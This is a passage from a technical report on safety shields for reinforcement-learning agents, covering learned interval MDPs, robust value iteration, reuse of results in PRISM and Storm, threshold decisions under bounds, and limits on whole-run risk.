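The table shows them applied to "cross" with w = 10 and δ = 0.01. The Hoeffding intervals are centred on plain frequencies, and the linearly updating interval starts at [0, 1] with strength 10.

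| Safe crossings | Smoothed estimate | Hoeffding | Linearly updating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 96 of 100 | 0.890 | [0.797, 1] | [0.873, 0.964] |
| 960 of 1,000 | 0.952 | [0.909, 1] | [0.950, 0.960] |

At an observed frequency of 0.96, the lower Hoeffding limit reaches 0.95 only after about 26,500 crossings. The lower limit of the linearly updating interval reaches 0.95 after 1,000, but this interval is too narrow to serve as a confidence interval. If the true probability is 0.96, this interval contains it with probability 0.47 after 1,000 crossings and 0.06 after 100,000. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) also notes that the learned intervals may not include the true model. In Suilen and colleagues' experiments, the resulting predictions were still mostly cautious, and the method was the first to find an optimal policy in every environment.

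The Hoeffding guarantee also has a gap, because Galesloot and colleagues and Suilen and colleagues centre the interval on the smoothed estimate, while Hoeffding's inequality applies to the plain frequency. For example, with w = 10, five successors and δ = 0.01, an outcome seen in 99 of 100 tries gets an estimate of 0.745 and an interval that ends at 0.908, well below the observed frequency of 0.99. More data shrink this bias, and centring the interval on the plain frequency avoids it.

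### The robust Bellman update

Finding the worst distribution for one action doesn't require a general optimiser. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a procedure that needs only a sort:

1. Sort the successors by their current value, lowest first.
2. Give each successor its minimum probability.
3. Go through the list and raise each successor to its maximum until the probabilities add up to 1. The last one raised may get only part of its range.
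4. Compute the average value under this distribution.

The program does this for every action and keeps the best result. Suppose the first robot's creeping has the intervals below and the corridor's current value is 0.875.

| Successor | Value | Interval | Minimum | Added | Worst-case probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pit | 0 | [0.02, 0.10] | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Corridor | 0.875 | [0.50, 0.70] | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
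| Dock | 1 | [0.25, 0.45] | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The minimums add up to 0.77, which leaves 0.23 to distribute. The pit gets 0.08 and the corridor gets the remaining 0.15, so the value of creeping in this update is 0.65 · 0.875 + 0.25 = 0.819.

Suppose the robot has dashed more often, so that the chance of surviving a dash is between 0.75 and 0.85. At the end of the iteration, dashing has a robust value of 0.75 and creeping has a robust value of 0.7375. Creeping had the higher point estimate, 0.875 against 0.8, but the robust shield ranks dashing as safer because its outcome is less uncertain.

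### What a warm start can reuse

The robust update preserves order, like the ordinary one. If the intervals also keep the model graph fixed, the earlier convergence proof still applies. For pure safety, a program can therefore run graph precomputation once and then start from any previous values.

The program can also keep the sort order. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls interval sets "order compatible", because one worst-case distribution works for all value vectors with the same order. For the robot, the order is always pit, corridor, dock, so the worst-case distribution never changes during the iteration, and after the first sort the program solves an ordinary MDP.

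When new data arrives, the program can check the old order in one pass over the successors and sort again only if the order has changed. If the intervals have changed but the order hasn't, it redoes steps 2 to 4. Interval iteration needs two stored orders because the lower and upper values may rank the successors differently. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) computes the worst distribution separately for the lower and upper values.

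For an agent that moves on a grid, each action has only a few successors, so sorting them takes little time. The saving is larger in models where an action can lead to hundreds of states. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024), a solver for graphics processors, uses a parallel algorithm to sort successors by their current values at every step.

A program could also keep the old worst-case distributions while it runs many ordinary updates. But those distributions may no longer be the worst ones, so the resulting values can be too high, and a shield shouldn't use the values until robust updates have corrected them. If the program keeps the old policy instead, that policy's worst-case value on the new intervals is a lower bound, as its value was for models with single probabilities.

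### When the new intervals lie inside the old ones

If every new interval lies inside the old interval for the same transition, every model that fits the new intervals also fits the old ones. Under any fixed policy, the worst case over the new models is therefore at least as good as the worst case over the old ones. This also holds when the policy is chosen to make the worst case as good as possible, so the old robust values are lower bounds on the new ones. The argument covers pure safety, a fixed look-ahead and shields with a goal.

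For unbounded probabilities, value iteration can also soundly start from the old values. As with ordinary MDPs, value iteration for a shield with a goal converges from any values at or below the correct ones, even if end components remain. For pure safety, the program must do graph precomputation first.

The proof assumes that the old values are exact. If an iteration started at 1, decreased, and stopped early, the resulting vector may be too high. A vector that passed the lower test on the old intervals can still be used, because the new update takes each minimum over fewer distributions, so the vector also passes the test on the new intervals.

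If the new intervals lie inside the old ones, a threshold shield can stay in use while the program recomputes it. Except in fallback states, the new shield can only allow more actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a similar test for risk. They build a shield from any vector of risks that one robust update doesn't raise, and prove that the shield is sound if the risk at the start is within the limit. An old vector still passes this test after the intervals shrink in this way.

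### Why learned intervals are often not nested

More data make a Hoeffding interval shorter but move its centre. If we add a small batch of m trials to N earlier ones, the half-width η shrinks by about ηm/(2N), while the centre moves by about m/N times the difference between the batch's frequency and the old estimate. The new interval therefore lies inside the old one only if this difference is below about η/2.

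The lower limit of a linearly updating interval falls exactly when the batch's frequency is below that limit, and the upper limit rises when the frequency is above the upper limit. Suilen and colleagues state that a new interval need not be a subset of the old one.

Suppose 960 of the first 1,000 crossings were safe, but only 90 of the next 100 were. If an unsafe crossing always ends in the pit, the robust value of "cross" is the lower limit of its interval.

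| Estimator | Old interval | New interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding, δ = 0.01 | [0.9085, 1] | [0.9055, 1] |
| Linearly updating | [0.9505, 0.9604] | [0.9459, 0.9550] |

Both old values are higher than the new ones, so neither is a lower bound any more. With the linearly updating intervals, a shield that requires 0.95 would still allow "cross" if it used the old value, but would block it if it used the new one.

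Ordinary batches can cause such failures. If the true probability is 0.96, the lower Hoeffding limit falls whenever 93 or fewer of the 100 crossings are safe, which has a probability of about 11%. The linearly updating interval stays nested only if exactly 96 are safe, which has a probability of 20%.

With larger batches, a new Hoeffding interval is more likely to lie inside the old one. Suilen and colleagues start a new round when the count of some action or transition has doubled. If the number of crossings doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, the chance that the new interval lies inside the old one is above 99% for a true probability of 0.96 and about 82% for a true probability of 0.5. In a model with thousands of transitions, some new intervals will still extend outside the old ones. The program can then run the lower test on the old values, using a robust update instead of the ordinary one.

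Another solution is to intersect each new Hoeffding interval with the previous one, so that the intervals are always nested. The program must then divide the permitted error probability δ among the rounds, so that the chance of any interval missing the true probability is at most δ. For ten rounds and a total δ of 0.01 per transition, this makes each interval about 20% wider. Linearly updating intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true probability, and intersecting them would often exclude it.

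Nesting is also undesirable if the environment changes, because the old lower bounds should no longer hold when conditions become more dangerous. Suilen and colleagues account for this by capping the strength of old data. When they swapped the transition probabilities partway through a test, linearly updating intervals were the only method that found the optimal policy both before and after the change.

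### Intervals that touch 0

If a transition's lower limit is 0, the transition exists in some of the permitted models and not in others, so the interval MDP has no single model graph. Suppose "on" takes the robot from the corridor to the ledge with a probability between 0 and 0.3, and otherwise leaves it in place. For a shield with a goal, the worst case is a probability of 0. The robot then never leaves the corridor, so the corridor's value is 0, although the ledge's value is 0.75.

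With intervals, merging end components is also no longer sound. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* explains that the worst-case probabilities can trap the agent in one part of an end component, so the component's states may have different values.

Setting a small positive minimum for each lower limit prevents this. Galesloot and colleagues use 10⁻⁸, as do Brorholt and colleagues. With this minimum, the robot eventually reaches the ledge with probability 1, and the corridor's value is 0.75 too. The graph also stays the same in every round, so its stored analysis remains valid.

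But the floor doesn't make the iteration fast. Starting from 0, the corridor's value needs about 430 million updates to reach 0.74. A program that stops when no value changes by more than 10⁻⁶ would return almost 0, which is safe but too low to be useful. This is a good reason to keep an old lower bound if the intervals are nested.

As with smoothing, the designers must know which transitions can occur. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also handle the case where they don't. They use Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are computed from the binomial distribution and have a lower limit of 0 for unseen transitions. To rule out a transition, they assume that every real one has a probability of at least p. Once the lower limits of the observed successors add up to more than 1 − p, another successor would bring the total probability above 1. With p = 0.05 and an error probability of 0.0001, an action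 that always leads to the same state must be tried 194 times before all other successors can be ruled out.

### Recent solvers and shields

An interval MDP is equivalent to a game in which an opponent picks the probabilities, but writing this game out can take exponential space. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* avoids this by finding the worst distribution inside each update. The algorithm is a form of interval iteration with merged end components, and the implementation guesses the upper bound as in optimistic value iteration. The table compares its running times with PRISM's for computing expected total rewards on models with intervals. PRISM did not guarantee the precision of its results.

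| Model | States | New solver (seconds) | PRISM (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lake swarm | 20,736 | 60 | 68 |
| Frozen lake | 22,500 | 52 | 25 |
| Firewire | 46,878 | 78 | 111 |
| brp | 217,155 | 88 | 40 |

For other kinds of uncertainty sets, the new solver handled more than a million states in under a minute. The times in the table are long for models of this size. In experiments by Forejt and colleagues, ordinary value iteration took a quarter of a second on csma, which has 1.5 million states, though the tasks and machines differ. Reuse could therefore save more time on interval models than on ordinary ones. The published algorithm reuses nothing from earlier solves, since it takes only a model and a precision as inputs and computes new starting bounds each time.

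Galesloot and colleagues used Storm to solve the interval MDP for the offline shield described earlier. Their models other than PAC-MAN have 26, 50 and 64 states. They report no solving times and no reuse between data sets. With more data, the shield usually allowed more actions. In some benchmarks this lowered the reward of the shielded original policy, because the threshold θ stayed the same.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample every action between 10 and 20,000 times in a simulator, then run robust value iteration to get an upper bound on the risk in each state. Their shield also tracks a risk budget. It allows a choice of actions only if the worst-case expected budget after the step is no larger than the current one, which limits the risk of the whole run. The shield models have between 225 and 4,950 states. The paper gives no solving times and mentions no reuse between sample sizes.

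In their experiments, the robust shields met the required safety level, but with small samples the intervals were sometimes too wide to build a shield. The evidence is weak for strict safety requirements because each safety figure comes from 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, which is too few to distinguish a safety probability of 0.99 from one of 0.97.

Their theory can also be used to estimate how much an outdated risk vector may reduce the reward. If the vector is still valid but its values are up to e too high, and the risk it gives for the initial state is g below the limit, the possible loss of reward is proportional to e/(e + g), under conditions on the model and the rewards. With e = 0.01 and g = 0.04, this factor is 0.2. If the program reduces e to 0.001 and g stays about the same, the factor falls to about 0.02. A few updates from the old vector may therefore be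 worthwhile even when safety doesn't require them.

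## What PRISM and Storm offer for repeated checks

PRISM and Storm both solve a single model efficiently, but users have to program most of the reuse of results between models themselves. PRISM has no documented option for passing old values to a solver. Storm's Python interface accepts old values and policies as hints, but a solver may not use them.

### What became of the incremental prototypes

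Kwiatkowska et al. (2011) and Forejt et al. (2012) tested their incremental methods in extensions of PRISM. The 2012 paper describes its extension as a prototype and the work as ongoing, with a trial on a deployed system still to come. PRISM's manual page *Solution methods and options* lists neither method, and it describes no way to recompute only the affected SCCs or to start policy iteration from a stored policy.

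The closest documented method is topological value iteration, which solves the strongly connected components (SCCs) in order, as the first run of the 2011 method does. PRISM can combine it with interval iteration, but the documentation page describes no way to keep the SCCs or their values for the next model.

The 2012 prototype also avoided rebuilding most of the model. By default, PRISM builds the model automatically for a check by finding all states reachable from the initial states and computing the transition matrix. A learning loop that writes a new model description after every batch therefore triggers a full construction each time, even if only the probabilities have changed.

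### PRISM's methods and defaults

PRISM has four core engines, which should give the same results but differ in speed and memory use. The explicit engine stores the model in sparse matrices and similar structures. According to PRISM's *Computation engines*, it offers the widest choice of methods, and it is the only engine that supports MDPs with uncertain probabilities. The manual gives these options for ordinary MDPs:

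| Method | Switch | Engine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value iteration (default) | `-valiter` | Not limited to the explicit engine |
| Gauss-Seidel iteration | `-gs` | Explicit |
| Policy iteration | `-politer` | Explicit |
| Modified policy iteration | `-modpoliter` | Explicit, probabilities only |
| Linear programming | `-lp` | Explicit |
| Interval iteration | `-intervaliter` | Explicit |
| Topological value iteration | `-topological` | Explicit |

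Modified policy iteration evaluates each policy approximately, with a few steps of value iteration. If a user selects a method that the current engine lacks, PRISM switches to the explicit engine and prints a warning. That warning may go unread in an automatic loop, so it is better to specify the engine.

By default, PRISM stops when the largest relative difference between two successive vectors is below 10⁻⁶. In a state with a risk of 0.05, the last change must therefore be below 5 · 10⁻⁸. The switch `-absolute` selects absolute differences instead, and `-epsilon` changes the threshold. For interval iteration, the same settings apply to the difference between the lower and upper vectors, so they limit the error itself.

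PRISM also stops after 10,000 iterations by default and reports an error. The consensus model that needed 90,861 updates in the 2011 tutorial would exceed this limit. A learning loop has to catch the error and either raise the limit with `-maxiters` or keep the old shield if it is still safe. The lack of an error doesn't prove that the result is correct. *Interval Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2017) gives an example with 41 states for which PRISM returned about 0.1943, although the correct probability was 0.5.

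PRISM can also help with policy reuse if the user's program first removes every action from the new model except those the old policy chooses. This leaves a Markov chain, a model without choices. PRISM can solve Markov chains with several iterative methods, including Jacobi and Gauss-Seidel, but these use the same stopping rule as above, so their results may be slightly too high or too low. A user who needs a guaranteed lower bound from the old policy can instead run interval iteration, which also works for Markov chains.

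A shield needs values for every state the agent may enter, but PRISM builds only the states reachable from the initial states. In the mailing-list thread started by Cleaveland, Norman pointed to PRISM's `init … endinit` construct, which allows multiple initial states, so the user can include every state where an episode may begin.

### Hints in Storm

Storm has been open source since 2017. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes a modular design with about 15 solvers and a Python interface, Stormpy, for building other tools. Stormpy lets a program keep a model in memory and check it repeatedly. For small shields, not having to start a new process and rebuild the model each round may save more time than reusing values.

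A check in Stormpy starts from a `CheckTask` object, which contains the property. Its method `set_hint` attaches a hint object that "may speed up the solver". The object can hold three kinds of information from an earlier run:

- The result hint is a list of numbers, such as the old risks. Stormpy's `get_values` returns such a list for all states after a check.
- The scheduler hint is a policy. The documentation describes it as close to the optimal one, which an old policy often is.
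- The "maybe" states are those whose probability the graph analysis has not fixed at 0 or 1. A further setting restricts the computation to these states.

A mistake in the third kind is the most dangerous. The documentation warns that Storm assumes the set of maybe states is correct, so an outdated set can produce the same unsafe result as holding a state at 1 after its first slip. A wrong result hint or policy can slow the solver down or make it stop too early, but it is less serious for pure safety because further updates would correct the error.

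All three kinds also depend on the numbering of the states. Suppose the corridor, ledge, dock and pit have the numbers 0 to 3, and a new transition leads to a new state, a ditch. If the rebuilt model gives the ditch the number 2, the dock and the pit move to 3 and 4. An unadjusted list would give the dock's old value to the ditch and the pit's old value to the dock. Stormpy can look up a state's number from the values of its variables, so a program can store old results under those values and match them to the new numbers after each rebuild. A stored policy must also be converted if the order of the actions changes.

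Hints are available only for ordinary floating-point checks. The separate class for exact checks, `ExactCheckTask`, has no method for setting one.

### When a hint can have no effect

For a shield with a goal, Storm may have to merge end components before solving the equations. The merged model has fewer states than the original, so a result hint with one number per original state no longer fits. Storm would have to convert the hint or ignore it. Ignoring it is more likely and also safer, since the old values kept states s and t at 0.9 in the earlier example.

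A program can merge the end components itself using Stormpy's end component eliminator, which returns the merged matrix and tables that map old states to new ones and new rows to old ones. As long as the graph stays the same, the program can reuse these tables to copy new probabilities into the merged matrix. It can then apply its own warm start to that matrix without risking a spurious solution.

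A shield that only avoids bad states needs no merging, so a result hint is most likely to be useful there.

Storm 1.12.0.1 also has solvers with guaranteed bounds, which use interval iteration, sound value iteration, optimistic value iteration and value iteration with guessing. A result hint comes with no proof that it is a valid bound, so a correct solver must test it first or start without it. In the optimistic solver, the function that makes a guess receives the current vectors, a margin and at most one lower and one upper limit for all states. It has no separate argument for a vector of old risks, so using old risks as the first guess would require changing the code.

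A small test can show whether an installed version uses a result hint with ordinary value iteration. The test computes the minimal risk for the first robot, whose true risk is 0.125 in both the corridor and the ledge, with an absolute threshold of 0.01. If the solver starts from a hint of 0.125 for both states, the first update changes nothing and it returns 0.125. If it does not use the hint and starts from 0, it stops with both risks between about 0.10 and 0.12, depending on the update order. The program should select the solver explicitly, because the test is inconclusive if Storm chooses a method that finds the exact value with or without the hint.

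A result hint is useless for h-step probabilities, which always need a cold start.

A newer version of Stormpy includes a function that turns an ordinary model into an interval model by adding the same uncertainty to every transition. Learned intervals usually differ in width because the agent tries some actions more often than others, so a learning loop would still have to set them individually. The function's default lower limit on transition probabilities is 0.0001, compared with the 10⁻⁸ that Galesloot and colleagues used. With a limit of 0.0001, the earlier corridor example would need about 43,000 updates to reach 0.74 instead of 430 million. But a higher limit is also a stronger assumption about the rarest transitions.

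### Checking many parameter values at once

Storm also accepts models in which some probabilities are parameters. Its command-line tool for these models has an experimental sampling mode for quickly checking many parameter values. Storm typically assumes that the parameters are graph-preserving, meaning that no permitted value makes a transition appear or disappear. The undecided states are then the same for every set of values, so a program can find them once and pass them as a hint in each later check. For parametric Markov chains, Stormpy can list the conditions under which the graph stays the same, and a program can test new estimates against them.

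Repeated sampling works well for a loop in which the transitions stay the same and only their estimated probabilities change, especially if a few estimates appear in many places, like the turn probabilities of Jansen's ghosts. If every transition has its own estimate, the model needs thousands of parameters and the advantage is much less clear.

Storm can avoid some checks by proving a property for a whole region of parameter values. The documentation demonstrates this on a protocol that sends data over two unreliable channels. The model has 135 states, which Storm reduces to 43 before the analysis. With both reliabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, Storm took 0.007 seconds to prove that the probability of an error is at most 0.9999 everywhere in the region. The stricter limit of 0.99 doesn't hold everywhere. Storm divided the region into 19 parts and proved the limit for seven of them, which cover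 95.3% of the area.

If new estimates fall into one of those seven parts, the limit still holds and the program doesn't need another check. The result concerns one property at the initial state, so the method can confirm that the system as a whole still meets a requirement. It doesn't replace the shield's table, because a shield needs action values in every state.

Another mode computes a formula that gives the probability for any parameter values. For a fixed policy, updating the result then only requires inserting the new estimates into the formula. Forejt and colleagues note that an earlier method of this kind is efficient for Markov chains but blows up exponentially on MDPs, and that it can't handle changes to the graph.

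### Tempest

Tempest, an extension of Storm, computes shields. Hensel and colleagues wrote in 2020 that Storm did not support stochastic games, in which several players choose actions. A version of Tempest's code from about four years ago, which contains Storm 1.6.3, adds step-bounded probabilities for such games.

Tempest's overview doesn't mention a way to reuse results from one run in the next, so a learning loop that uses Tempest should allow time for a full computation in every round.

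### One safe update cycle

The procedure below is for a threshold shield that avoids bad states without a fixed look-ahead. It uses minimal risks instead of safety probabilities. The exit times are the values w(s) from the earlier method for repairing bounds.

```
1. Write the new probabilities into the matrix.
2. If a transition has appeared or disappeared:
       rebuild the model and repeat the graph analysis;
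       assign the old risks to the new state numbers.
3. Solve for the minimal risks, with the old risks as a hint.
4. Apply one Bellman update to the result.
   If any risk rises:
       add (largest rise × exit time) to each undecided risk,
       with a maximum of 1.
5. Apply one Bellman update to the result of step 4.
   If any risk still rises:
       run interval iteration from 0 and 1;
       use its upper bounds as the risks.
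6. For each state s and action a:
       Q(s, a) = 1 − Σ T(s, a, s′) · risk(s′)
       allow a if Q(s, a) ≥ 1 − θ.
7. Store the risks, the undecided states and the graph.
```

The test in step 5 is the inductive check stated in terms of risk. Risks that pass it are valid upper bounds, apart from rounding errors, no matter how the solver handled the hint and even if the exit times are out of date.

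Suppose creeping again becomes more dangerous for the first robot, raising its true risk from 0.125 to 0.15. Starting from the old risks and using PRISM's default stopping rule, ordinary value iteration would stop after 45 updates. The ledge's risk would then be too low by about 0.0000002 and the corridor's by about 0.0000003, and the next update would raise the corridor's by 0.00000013. With exit times of 4 and 5, step 4 increases both risks to about 0.1500003. The increased values pass step 5, so the program has a proved upper bound without running interval iteration.

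| Step | PRISM | Storm through Stormpy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change probabilities | Build the model again from its description | Overwrite matrix entries or build a new matrix |
| Detect a change in the graph | User's program | User's program; conditions available for parametric chains |
| Analyse the graph | Automatic | Automatic, or supplied as a hint |
| Pass old risks | No documented option | Result hint |
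| Solve with bounds | Interval iteration | Interval, sound or optimistic value iteration |
| Run the inductive check | User's program | User's program |
| Get the risks of all states | Write them to a file | `get_values` |
| Compute and compare action values | User's program | User's program |

With PRISM, step 3 has to solve from scratch, without the hint. If it uses interval iteration, steps 4 and 5 are unnecessary, apart from rounding errors. With Storm, the user's program has to apply the Bellman updates itself, and a plain Python loop does this much more slowly than Storm's compiled code. The difference hardly matters for a few thousand states, but for millions, a sparse-matrix library is a better choice, because otherwise the check could take longer than computing a new solution with guaranteed bounds.

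## From recomputed values to allowed and blocked actions

After each recomputation, the shield compares every action value with the threshold 1 − θ. The program only has to determine which side of the threshold each value is on, and it can often do this long before the iteration converges.

### Deciding from bounds

Suppose the program has valid lower and upper bounds on the state values, V_low and V_up. Every action value then lies between

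Q_low(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · V_low(s′) and Q_up(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · V_up(s′).

The program allows the action if Q_low is at least 1 − θ and blocks it if Q_up is below 1 − θ. Otherwise it continues the iteration and tests the action again. With θ = 0.05, the shield requires 0.95:

| Action | Bounds | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detour | [0.97, 0.99] | allow |
| Cross | [0.93, 0.96] | iterate further |
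| Jump | [0.90, 0.94] | block |

Only "cross" needs more work. If later updates narrow its bounds to [0.951, 0.958], the program can allow it and stop, even if the value of "detour" is still uncertain by 0.02.

For the first robot with θ = 0.15, the program can block dashing before the first update, because dashing leads only to the dock and the pit, whose values are fixed. Starting from bounds of 0 and 1, interval iteration determines whether to allow creeping after six updates and "on" after seven. It needs 50 updates to bring the gap between the bounds below 10⁻⁶.

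Old results become more useful under this rule because they only have to be accurate enough to decide whether to allow or block an action. The patrolling robot's old value of 0.8 was a lower bound on its new value of 0.95. With θ = 0.25, the shield can use that bound to allow the patrol immediately, while a cold start takes 156 updates to reach the same decision.

A blocked action may still be the safest one in its state, so the program can drop it from the Bellman update only if the bounds show that another action is safer, as in the elimination method of Dai and colleagues. In the table, the bounds show that "detour" is safer than both "cross" and "jump", but the program must still determine whether the shield allows "cross".

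### Actions on the threshold

The closer an action value is to 1 − θ, the longer the decision takes. For the patrolling robot, interval iteration from 0 and 1 needs the following numbers of updates to decide whether it may continue its patrol:

| θ | Required safety | Decision | Updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | allow | 293 |
| 0.06 | 0.94 | allow | 454 |
| 0.051 | 0.949 | allow | 683 |
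| 0.05 | 0.95 | none | no limit |
| 0.049 | 0.951 | block | 390 |
| 0.04 | 0.96 | block | 161 |

With θ = 0.05, the true value is exactly on the threshold. After n updates, the lower bound is 0.95 · (1 − 0.99ⁿ), which never reaches 0.95, and the upper bound is 0.95 + 0.05 · 0.99ⁿ, which never falls below it. In exact arithmetic the program would run forever, and in floating-point arithmetic the decision would depend on rounding. Ordinary counts can produce such a tie, as 95 dockings and 5 falls did here.

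Published shields also differ on whether to allow an action whose value equals 1 − θ. Brorholt and colleagues allow it, while Galesloot and colleagues require a strictly higher value.

The program ends the iteration with a conservative tie rule, which blocks any undecided action whose bounds are less than a small width ε apart. Every action the shield allows still meets the threshold, and any action it wrongly blocks has a value below 1 − θ + ε. With ε = 0.001, the program stops after 688 updates and blocks the patrol.

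### When no action passes

If no action in a state reaches 1 − θ, the shield allows every action whose value is within κ of the best. Galesloot and colleagues introduced this rule and set κ between 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the benchmark. Their safety theorem assumes that every state has an action above the threshold, so it doesn't cover states where this rule applies.

Such states can be common. In the experiments by Brorholt and colleagues, where κ was 0.01, the default shield usually stopped depending on the fallback after one or two model updates. But in the aircraft environment it kept using the fallback most of the time, because learning how the other plane moves takes more data. In some cases, shields based on Hoeffding intervals never had estimates precise enough to stop using the fallback.

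The fallback compares action values, so an error in the highest value can change whether other actions are allowed, even when their own values are correct. Suppose κ = 0.01 and the true values are 0.940 for "brake", 0.932 for "turn" and 0.925 for "coast".

| Computed value of "brake" | Lowest value allowed | Actions allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.940 (correct) | 0.930 | brake, turn |
| 0.945 | 0.935 | brake |
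| 0.934 | 0.924 | brake, turn, coast |

Underestimating safety is harmless under a fixed threshold, but here it allows "coast". The program therefore needs upper bounds as well as lower bounds. It should allow an action only if the action's lower bound is at least the highest upper bound in the state minus κ. Once each action's lower and upper bounds are at most κ apart, at least one action passes this test, so κ = 0.01 doesn't require a precision of 10⁻⁶.

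The tie rule can also make the shield less safe if it triggers the fallback. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and a state has two actions, with true values of 0.9504 and 0.942. With ε = 0.001, the tie rule may block the first action even though it meets the threshold. No action then passes, so the fallback allows both. To prevent this, the program can allow only the action with the highest lower bound whenever a state has undecided actions but none that certainly passes.

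A similar jump occurs even with exact values. If new data lower the best action's value from 0.951 to 0.949, the shield starts to allow actions with values down to 0.939, which gives the agent more freedom in a state that has become slightly more dangerous.

### Numerical and statistical error

In a learned model, the numerical error is usually much smaller than the error in the estimated probabilities. For a probability estimated from 1,000 samples, the 95% Hoeffding interval extends

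√(ln(2/0.05) / (2 · 1,000)) ≈ 0.043

to either side. Reducing this to 10⁻⁶ would take about 1.8 trillion samples. The intervals are even wider if all of them have to be right at once. In a model with 1,600 transitions and a total error probability of 0.1, each one extends about 0.072 to either side.

A numerical precision of 10⁻⁶ therefore adds little to the shield's accuracy. For the patrolling robot, stopping at a gap of 0.001 cuts the number of updates from 1,375 to 688.

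Hamel-De le Court and colleagues separate the two errors in a bound on how much reward their shield can cost. If the total reward of every run lies between −B and B, the loss compared with the best safe policy is at most 2B times

e/(e + g) + ηH/(c + ηH),

under conditions on the model. The first term is the earlier factor for an error of e in the stored risks and a distance of g between the initial risk and the limit. The second comes from the learned model. In it, η is the largest total variation distance between a true distribution and one that the intervals permit, H bounds the expected number of steps until the outcome is settled, and c is the margin by which some policy stays below the risk limit in the worst case.

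With η = 0.04, H = 5 and g = c = 0.04, the second term is 0.83. Reducing e from 0.001 to 10⁻⁶ lowers the first term from 0.024 to almost 0, so collecting more data would help far more than iterating longer.

But even a tiny numerical error can invalidate a guarantee if it is in the wrong direction. Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every action their shield allows meets the threshold, but their proof uses the exact worst-case values of the interval model. Suppose the threshold is 0.95, an action's exact worst-case value is 0.9499995, and an iteration that comes down from 1 stops at 0.9500003. The shield allows the action, although the theorem doesn't apply to it. The confidence level doesn't cover this error because it only accounts for unrepresentative samples.

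The remedy is to compare the threshold with a proved lower bound. An iteration that rises from 0 also errs on the safe side, and an h-step computation has only rounding errors, with no convergence error. The program can treat the numerical error as negligible only if it has a bound on that error. The stuck robot's iteration passed a convergence test with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ while its computed risk was still wrong by 0.4.

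### The risk of a whole run

Even if the model and all values are exact, a threshold shield guarantees only that, except in fallback states, after each allowed action the agent can still keep its future risk at or below θ. The risk of a whole run can exceed θ, as in the earlier four-step chain.

Heck and colleagues give a similar example with three states. In each of the first two, the agent can choose between a harmless action and one that ends in a bad state with probability 0.1. In the third, a risk of 0.1 is unavoidable. With θ = 0.2, a threshold shield allows both risky actions, because each has a risk of 0.19 if the agent is careful afterwards. An agent that takes both has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

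The relative rule of Jansen and colleagues has the same weakness. Heck and colleagues prove that, for every δ and every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which this rule allows behaviour that no safe policy could produce.

Their proof that no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive uses a model with one random branch. The agent reaches a left or a right state with probability 0.5 each, and in either state it can choose a harmless action or a fatal one. The risk limit is 0.5. A policy that chooses the fatal action only on the left is safe, and so is one that chooses it only on the right, so a maximally permissive shield must allow both. But since the shield observes only the branch that the agent takes, it also allows a policy that chooses the fatal action on both sides and always ends in a bad state.

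The "optimistic" shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on all other branches. For each choice, it multiplies the extra risk compared with the safest choice by the probability of reaching that point, and adds the result to a running total. It blocks any choice that would take the total above a budget, which is the risk limit minus the minimal risk at the start.

In the example with three states, the budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first risky action uses 0.09. The second would add 0.9 · 0.09 = 0.081 and exceed the budget, so the shield blocks it. If the agent was careful in the first state, the shield allows the risky action in the second. But with the random branch, each fatal action uses the whole budget of 0.5, so the optimistic shield allows both and the total risk is 1.

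A "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst case for the other branches. It is always safe, but in the experiments it allowed the same actions as a shield that permits only the safest ones.

Heck and colleagues therefore also construct shields from recorded behaviour. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then add the agent's recorded choices one at a time. After each addition, they compute the risk of the most dangerous policy the shield would allow, and keep the choice only if that risk is within the limit. An offline version uses existing logs, while an online version updates the shield after each episode.

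The table shows results for agents that maximise reward and ignore safety. Each cell gives the agent's risk under the shield and the share of its actions that the shield allowed. The additive rule, like the κ fallback, compares actions by the difference in their risk.

| Model and risk limit | Risk without shield | Safest actions only | Additive rule | Offline | Online |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
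| Corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% | 0.100; 20% |
| Power management, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.050; 85% | 0.047; 84% |
| Drone, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.200; 66% | 0.160; 54% |
| Large drone model, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.200; 74% | 0.197; 73% |

In the power management and drone models, the additive rule blocked no actions and the agent exceeded the limit. In the large drone model, the rule happened to meet the limit while allowing more actions than the constructed shields did.

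Computing the minimal risks took less than a second, even for the largest model (87,000 states). In most cases, 40,000 construction steps brought the offline shield close to its final permissiveness. The guarantee requires full knowledge of the MDP. In a learning loop, new estimates would change the risk of the choices already added, so the program would have to check the whole shield again.

Heck and colleagues show that updating a constructed shield after every step can allow unsafe policies, even though each shield in the sequence is safe. With the random branch, the shield could allow the fatal action on the left when a run arrives there, and the fatal action on the right when a run arrives there instead. Allowing either action alone is safe, but allowing both makes a bad state certain. Updating only between episodes avoids this.

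### A shield with a risk budget

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* limits the risk of the whole run by making the agent divide a risk budget in advance. The budget starts at the risk limit p. At each step, the agent chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, together with a budget for every possible next state. The choice has to meet two conditions:

- The expected budget after the step is no larger than the current one.
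- No state gets a budget below β, a proved upper bound on its minimal risk.

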